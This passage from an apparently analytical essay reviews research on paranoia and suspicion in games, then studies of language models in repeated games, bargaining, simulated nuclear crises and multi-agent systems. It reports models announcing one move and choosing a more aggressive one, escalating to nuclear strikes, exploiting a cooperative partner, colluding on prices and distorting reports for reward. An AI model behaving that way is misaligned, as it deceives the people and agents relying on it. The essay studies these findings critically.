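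There is better evidence that paranoid people over-attribute harmful intent. In *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, Raihani and Bell (2017) tested 3,229 people from the general population with a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. Participants attributed more harmful intent to unfair dictators than to fair ones, and those with more paranoid thoughts attributed more harmful intent to both. But this doesn't show that more paranoid participants reasoned more deeply, because a dictator has no need to disguise anything, and people can think a dictator is spiteful without considering what the dictator believes they think.

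Slow learning is another possible explanation. *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent* modelled the choices of 1,784 people in a series of dictator games, and linked paranoid beliefs to weaker learning about partners and more uncertainty about them. A person who learns slowly will hold on to a bad first impression for longer, however deeply they reason about the other player. The over-sensitive alarm that Alon and colleagues describe in their work on deception would also produce suspicion without deeper reasoning.

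Alon and colleagues propose an experiment that could help separate these explanations. People would play the ultimatum game against computer senders of several levels, with at least 12 rounds against each. If paranoia comes from reasoning too deeply, paranoid players should do badly against simple senders and as well as anyone else against the deceptive one. If they are just slow learners, they should have trouble with both kinds of sender. Alon and colleagues also predict that drugs that block certain dopamine receptors would reduce the tendency to reason too deeply.

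It's also unclear whether suspicious people are docile. *Conflict and cooperation in paranoia* reports that paranoia affected people's decisions to punish a dictator, and checks whether a tendency to see harmful intent explained this. The trapped receiver, by contrast, punishes nobody. The ordinary negotiators in *From self-prediction to self-defeat* (2003) are a closer parallel. Some predicted that they would become more competitive against a very competitive opponent, but others who did expect such an opponent became less competitive and set less ambitious limits in advance. This second group conceded because of what they expected, as the receiver does, although they expected a tough opponent and the receiver thinks its opponent is random.

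### Would a less rigid receiver escape?

The trap depends on a receiver that assumes any strategic partner is exactly one level below it. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that beliefs spread over several levels might solve the problem. The usual way to do this, called a cognitive hierarchy, gives a level-k agent the following probability that its partner is at level h, for each h below k:

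$$P_k(h) = \frac{\lambda^h/h!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\lambda^i/i!}$$

A larger λ puts more weight on partners at higher levels. If λ is 1.5, a level-3 agent expects levels 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of about 28, 41 and 31 per cent. In the ultimatum game, senders are only at level 0 or 2, so the probabilities for those two levels rise to about 47 and 53 per cent. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) also lets the agent start unsure of λ and learn it from experience.

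To check how this would affect the trap, suppose a level-0 threshold sender always opens at 0, and a level-2 sender opens at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with equal probability. The strict receiver starts with a probability of 1/2 for a random sender and 1/2 for a level-2 sender. The flexible receiver starts with 1/3 for each of these and 1/3 for the level-0 threshold sender. The table shows each receiver's beliefs after the first offer, in per cent.

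| Opening offer | Receiver | Random | Level-0 threshold | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strict | 100 | not considered | 0 |
| 0 | Flexible | 8 | 92 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Strict | 27 | not considered | 73 |
| 0.3 | Flexible | 27 | 0 | 73 |

The flexible receiver recognises the threshold sender at once and loses none of its protection against the deceiver. It would still be slow to recognise a random sender, because it still considers that the sender might be the deceiver.

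The remedy looks very good, and the objection looks serious. The trap seems to come mostly from the strict assumption, and much less from depth itself. Alon and colleagues say that the remedy would need more computation, and Alon repeats this in his 2026 summary of the work. The extra computation may be small in this game, because the level-3 receiver already simulates threshold senders inside its model of the deceiver. With more levels and more types of partner, the agent has to plan for many more possibilities at once, and it still has no model of a partner at its own level or above.

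Most people don't seem to hold the strict assumption either. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026), Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues had 553 people play versions of rock-paper-scissors against each other or against programs. A model in which players spread their beliefs over several levels and revise them after each move explained the choices better than simpler learning models. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes the same model as one in which a level-1 player is certain that its opponent is at level 0 and only higher-level players are unsure.

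Some of the programs stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time, and players weren't told when the level changed. About 78 per cent of the people who faced them worked out the correct levels, though they scored less against deeper opponents. This weakens the case for the strict receiver as a model of people in general. It may still describe a minority, since people varied a lot in how quickly they adapted. Alon and colleagues expect most people to adjust their depth successfully, and paranoid people to reduce theirs more slowly.

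A receiver could also reject some offers as a test. It loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 0, and low offers are the ones worth testing. Suppose the receiver rejects anything below 0.5 for the first five rounds. Against a random sender, it loses an average of 0.09 a round, or 0.45 in all. A threshold sender would raise its offer from 0 to 0.5 in that time, and the receiver could then collect 0.5 in each of the remaining seven rounds, or 3.5 in total, whereas the trapped receiver gets almost nothing. If we ignore deceivers, the test raises the receiver's expected total when the chance of a threshold sender is above about one in nine.

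Testing alone wouldn't give a strict receiver the right belief, because it has no hypothesis about threshold senders. It might decide that it faces a level-2 sender, since these also raise their offers after rejections. That belief would also be wrong, but it would lead the receiver to keep rejecting low offers, which is the right thing to do here.

Some old experiments suggest that people do relax when their checks turn up nothing. *Persuasive Communication in Functional Organizations* (Kelley, 1968) describes a game in which one player relies on another's reports about a shuffled deck of cards and can check them at a cost to both players. The other player was a programmed sequence of answers. When all the answers were true, even people who had been suspicious at the start soon checked less. But when some early answers were false and all the later ones were true, people kept checking. Costly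 checks can therefore reduce unfounded suspicion, but they seem less effective after the other player has lied.

### Competitive players who meet only competition

The simulated receiver gives in because of its false belief. People can also hold beliefs that provoke conflict, and then take the conflict as confirmation. In *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, Kelley and Stahelski (1970) argued that competitive people think everyone is competitive, while cooperative people expect to meet both kinds.

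They based this on experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, one of which Kelley's 1968 report summarises. Players stated privately how cooperative they intended to be. The experimenters sorted them into strongly cooperative, weakly cooperative and non-cooperative players, and paired them in different combinations. The non-cooperative players only wanted to maximise their own scores, and had not set out to harm anyone. The experimenters stopped the game several times to ask each player to judge the other's intentions. Observers made the same judgements.

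People judged non-cooperative players more accurately than chance, whoever those players were paired with. They judged cooperative players better than chance only when the partner was also cooperative. Most of their errors were to see a cooperative player as more like the partner. Kelley considered whether people were projecting their own attitudes onto others, but the evidence suggested that cooperative players began to act like their partner when that partner was non-cooperative. Non-cooperative players acted the same with everyone.

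As a result, cooperative players see some partners cooperate and others compete, and conclude that people differ. Competitive players mostly see competition, and can't see how the same partners behave with someone else. In mixed pairs, the cooperative players held their partners more responsible for how the game had gone, but the competitive players didn't see this difference.

This fits the definition of a self-confirming belief better than the simulated trap does. The competitive player correctly believes that its partners compete, but it never finds out that it is wrong about how they would have responded to cooperation. A competitor who paid attention could still have told cooperative players from competitive ones, because cooperative players were more likely to keep cooperating after a partner failed to return the favour.

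Kelley and Stahelski also found that people with authoritarian attitudes tended to act and think like the competitive players, and less authoritarian people like the cooperative ones. This correlation is consistent with their account, but it can't show that the beliefs came from the interactions.

Later researchers were not convinced that the pattern was general. Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, note that some data seem to contradict its basic predictions, and that a different account of how people process information might explain the findings. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, say earlier tests left the pattern's validity in some doubt, and ask whether cooperators and competitors are stable types of people or roles they adopt. The game may also exaggerate the effect because it offers only two moves.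 A cooperative player who wants to avoid exploitation has to defect, which looks the same as competing.

In a follow-up that Kelley describes, weakly cooperative players met a partner programmed to be cooperative and easily influenced. After ten rounds, the experimenters told some players that the partner was following their lead and others that it wasn't. Both groups then judged the partner's intentions better than players who had heard nothing about influence. Kelley calls the result tentative, but it suggests that asking "how much of this is my doing?" may help, even when a false hint prompts the question.

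*From Glue to Gasoline*, however, found in experiments that taking a competitor's perspective made people more likely to behave unethically, apparently to protect themselves from what the competitor might do.

Even a partner who never retaliates can arouse suspicion. *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (O'Grady, 1970) describes a 1965 experiment by Shure, Meeker and Hansford in which two players needed the same communication channel and only one could succeed at a time. One player was a simulated pacifist that always let the other go first. When the pacifist explained its intentions, some people stopped dominating it. Those who continued said it was trying to embarrass and deceive them.

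This is much closer to adversarial modelling than anything in the simulations, because the players saw a hostile strategy in a partner that had done nothing hostile. But they may have decided to dominate first and found the reason afterwards. In O'Grady's own experiment with 120 people, players cooperated less with a partner who always cooperated than with one whose cooperation depended on theirs. Some of them may have cooperated less just because they noticed that they could do so without consequences.

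## Language models against rivals in repeated games and simulated crises

O'Grady's experiment couldn't distinguish distrusting a partner from exploiting one. Experiments on language models have the same problem, even though a model can write out its reasons.

### One defection in ten rounds

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 in games of ten rounds. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. GPT-4 played against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that one defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again.

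This looks like a grudge, but it also raised GPT-4's score. Defecting in the last nine rounds earned it 90 points and the program none. If GPT-4 had forgiven the program, each would have earned 72. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 beforehand that the program would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. It had no reason to expect another defection after round one, so its play in that version was exploitation rather than suspicion.

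GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The payoffs were the same, so the hint must have changed either how GPT-4 interpreted the defection or which response it treated as suitable. People also forgive more readily after such a hint, though the experiments showing this used games with no known last round. Rewording the game made much less difference. In all but two of the versions Akata and colleagues tried, both players cooperated in at most a tenth of the rounds.

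They also asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, mainly in a coordination game. In this game, two players choose between football and ballet and get nothing if they choose differently. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often solve this by taking turns, so one opponent was a program that alternated. GPT-4 always chose its own favourite, which averages 5 points a round against that program, whereas taking turns would have averaged 8.5.

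When asked for a forecast, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only watching two other players. But it didn't act on its predictions when choosing its own moves. Having to predict before choosing improved its coordination. It also led to more coordination and joint cooperation with human players, who more often believed they were playing a person.

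The stronger models generally scored higher when all five played each other across 1,224 games. GPT-4 averaged 85 per cent of the most it could have earned, and Llama 2 averaged 70 per cent. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 seems to have outscored the others mostly by defecting. But these averages combine all opponents, so they don't show whether GPT-4 gained most from the weakest ones.

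### Disposition and depth in bargaining

Unlike the earlier bargaining simulations, which varied the agents' depth of reasoning but not their goals, *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) varied both in an ultimatum game between language models. A proposer and a responder had up to five rounds to agree on how to split $10, and both got nothing if they failed.

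The prompt made each agent greedy, fair or selfless. It also gave one of five instructions about reasoning:

- no reasoning
- ordinary step-by-step reasoning
- reasoning about the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions
- reasoning about the other agent's beliefs, desires and intentions
- reasoning about both

Yadav and colleagues call reasoning about oneself "zero-order" theory of mind and reasoning about the other agent "first-order", which is roughly level 1 in our numbering. None of the instructions called for level 2, the level at which Alon and colleagues' deceptive sender reasons.

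Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played 2,700 games. In each game, the agents had five chances to agree and got nothing if they failed. Two fair agents always agreed, almost always on the first offer. A greedy proposer and a selfless responder agreed in 95 per cent of games, and two greedy agents in 93.7 per cent, although these pairs usually needed several rounds.

Yadav and colleagues measured how far each opening offer was from what they expected of a person with the same disposition, and found that disposition affected this gap more than depth of reasoning did. They expected a greedy person to ask for at least 70 per cent, a fair one for half, and a selfless one for at most 30 per cent. Greedy and selfless proposers missed these targets by about 60 cents more than fair proposers did. The reasoning methods differed from each other by at most 16 cents, and agents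 that reasoned about the other player did only 2 cents better than agents that didn't reason at all.

The reasoning method had more effect on which offers responders accepted. Agents that reasoned about both players came about 50 cents closer to the expected share than agents with no reasoning. But when Yadav and colleagues redid the analysis to allow for similarities between repeated games, the effects of disposition mostly remained, while those of reasoning mostly did not.

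The expected shares are rough guesses, especially for selfless people, whom researchers have rarely studied in this game. Some of the apparent effect of disposition may therefore come from how those shares were chosen. The agents' choices of strategy are clearer evidence of an effect. In a version corrected in October 2026, Yadav and colleagues report that greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games, and fair proposers chose a fair one in 848 of 900.

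Greedy proposers still settled for only 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative keeps them from playing extreme roles fully, but they didn't test models without this training.

### Nuclear crises between three models

A bargaining game with one small prize gives a model little reason to fear its rival. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides did the following at the same time:

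1. They assessed the situation, their own abilities and the rival's honesty, including how well the rival could predict them.
2. They forecast the rival's next move.
3. They announced a move and then chose a real one, which could be different.

The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but didn't show the models the scores. All-out conventional war scored 100, and a first limited nuclear strike scored 450. The table uses these scores.

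| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of forecast error | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Rival's real move minus forecast, on average | −6 | −55 | +43 |
| Moves that matched the announcement | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Moves more aggressive than announced | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Moves less aggressive than announced | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
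| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |

Only Gemini expected noticeably more aggression than it met. GPT-5.2 expected less than it met, and Claude's overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, so the forecasts don't suggest that models are generally too suspicious. Claude often went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Claude described it in its own notes as a deliberate choice.

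The percentages for honesty are generous because Payne counted a move as matching if it was within 50 points of the announcement. A model could announce limited sanctions (20), order air strikes (60) and still count as consistent. He calls the larger gaps deception. But he writes in one appendix that neither side saw the other's announcement until the following turn, although elsewhere he treats announcements as a way to communicate within a turn. If each side saw the other's announcement only afterwards, a false one couldn't mislead the rival about that turn's move and could only affect how much the rival trusted later announcements.

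Payne thought Claude's pattern seemed the most calculated. Of its moves that scored below 200 for aggression, 84 per cent matched what it had announced. Of those between 200 and 500, 70 per cent were more aggressive than announced. Part of this pattern comes from sorting the moves by aggression, because an extreme move is more likely to be above the announcement than below it.

### A rival that changed near the deadline

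The worst forecasts came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

In one 20-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made threats that went further than its actions. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 would not use nuclear weapons on turn 19 and predicted all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes. The simulation included random accidents that made moves more aggressive than intended, and one of these turned the strikes into an attack on cities.

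This was a simulation error, since Gemini's model of GPT-5.2 fitted the earlier turns but not the end of the game. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint. However, in the reasoning he quotes, GPT-5.2 talks about losing territory with little time left and mentions no plan to lull Gemini. Gemini could have formed its false model without anyone intending to mislead it, like Ganzfried and Sun's unlucky poker player.

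GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because of an accident. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and Claude never did. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their original positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. After a nuclear-level move, the rival became less aggressive only a quarter of the time. Because no model made a concession, none could observe how its rival would have responded to one, much as Kelley and Stahelski's competitors never saw how their partners behaved with someone else.

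### How far the crisis invited hostility

Under Payne's rules, the side that chose the more aggressive move generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its rival conceded more. Both states counted as destroyed only if they both chose 1,000, an attack on cities, on the same turn, so a model could win by attacking cities when its rival did not.

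The briefings were hostile too. One state's leader read that its rival was erratic and ideologically driven, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and the other read that its rival was an imperialist power. In one scenario, both sides read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that only striking first would save them. A model that believed this briefing and prepared for an attack had evidence for its suspicion, so its behaviour doesn't meet our definition of adversarial modelling.

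Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefings. The briefings therefore weren't the only cause, but they could still have made all three models more aggressive. Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, because games with deadlines used different scenarios from games without them. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines described a threat to the state's survival. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mineral deposits, which had a deadline and no such threat, so the deadline probably did matter.

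The best comparison comes from three games in a single scenario, in which allies were watching for signs of weakness. Claude and Gemini reached 850 and finished in 16 turns. Claude and GPT-5.2 reached 575 in 19 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going above 125, the score for announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, even against Claude. One game per pairing is weak evidence, but it suggests that the models had different tendencies from the start and that GPT-5.2 didn't simply copy its rival's aggression.

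We can't tell from these games whether reasoning about the rival made the models more aggressive. Payne writes that the models reasoned about each other's beliefs spontaneously, but his prompts asked them to do so on every turn. Running the games without asking for the assessment and forecast would show what difference they made.

### Manipulation in groups of agents

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for harmful strategies in more ordinary settings, such as selling goods, sharing computers and passing work along a chain. They defined each kind of failure in advance, did not instruct the agents to cheat, and repeated every simulation while changing one feature of the interaction at a time.

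Huang and colleagues report that group failures were frequent across their simulations. Seller agents gradually came to keep prices high, though they had no channel for agreeing to do so. When several agents needed the same cheap computing time, two sometimes moved each other's jobs forward and left the rest waiting. Agents could pay a fee to guarantee a place in the queue, and the researchers varied the fee to see how often a few agents captured most of the cheap time. Other simulations tested whether an agent would distort a report to raise its own reward, or use private knowledge of a negotiating partner's limits to take nearly all the gains.

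These behaviours don't all require recursive modelling. A seller can learn that high prices are profitable without considering what other sellers believe, and a negotiator who already knows the other side's limit benefits from better information, not deeper reasoning. Distorting a report is closer to what the deceptive sender in the ultimatum game does, because it benefits the agent only if the other agents believe the report.

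Warning the agents not to collude, or telling them to be fair, often failed when exploitation was still rewarded and nothing in the environment prevented it. This need not conflict with Yadav and colleagues' finding that a short description of an agent's disposition strongly affected its offers, because their agents bargained over a single prize for at most five rounds and had less opportunity to discover what was rewarded. Huang and colleagues suggest changing the incentives through rules such as audits or rewards for accurate reports.

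### Where the hostility comes from

A model that treats its rival as an enemy may have inferred hostility from the rival's behaviour. It may also be repeating a pattern from its training text, or playing a role that the prompt gave it. Some evidence supports each explanation.

Gemini's two games in the first-strike scenario suggest that it did respond to its rival's behaviour. In one, Claude doubted the report of an imminent attack, because the briefing noted large gaps in the intelligence, and opened by returning its forces to their original positions. Gemini then became less aggressive, and Claude gradually took advantage of this and won. In the other, GPT-5.2 announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while using nuclear weapons, and Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4.

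Training text could explain why GPT-4 forgives after a hint about mistakes, since people do the same and write about it. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that suitably calibrated models reproduced the overall pattern of human choices without being told to play particular kinds of people. Payne suggests that the models' readiness to use small nuclear weapons may come from Cold War writing that treated such weapons as usable. Neither point rules out that models infer intentions, because they could have learned to do so from human text.

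The prompt can also change a model's play when there is no behaviour from the other player to interpret. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* describes a one-off prisoner's dilemma between friends in which GPT-4 cooperated. Its stated reason was that it would have no chance to repair the friendship afterwards, whereas game theorists usually treat the lack of future rounds as a reason to defect.

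An experiment could separate these causes by replacing the rival with a program and varying its moves independently of the briefing. Suppose the program always makes concessions, as the simulated pacifist did with people. If a model is hostile to it after a hostile briefing and friendly after a neutral one, the briefing is the cause. If the model starts out hostile but becomes less so as the concessions continue, it is responding to the program's behaviour. A model that stays hostile under both briefings must either be already disposed to hostility or be exploiting a rival that never retaliates. The researchers could distinguish those two by making concessions more profitable than aggression.

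Testing for copied patterns is harder, because nobody can remove human conflict from a finished model's training. Researchers could compare versions of one model before and after it was trained to be cooperative, or use an unfamiliar game in which the usual human response is wrong. They could also tell only some of the models that a rival can make mistakes, as Akata and colleagues did, and vary how often the rival makes them. A model that reasons about intentions should forgive more as mistakes become more common, while one that only associates the word "mistake" with forgiveness should respond the same way at every rate.
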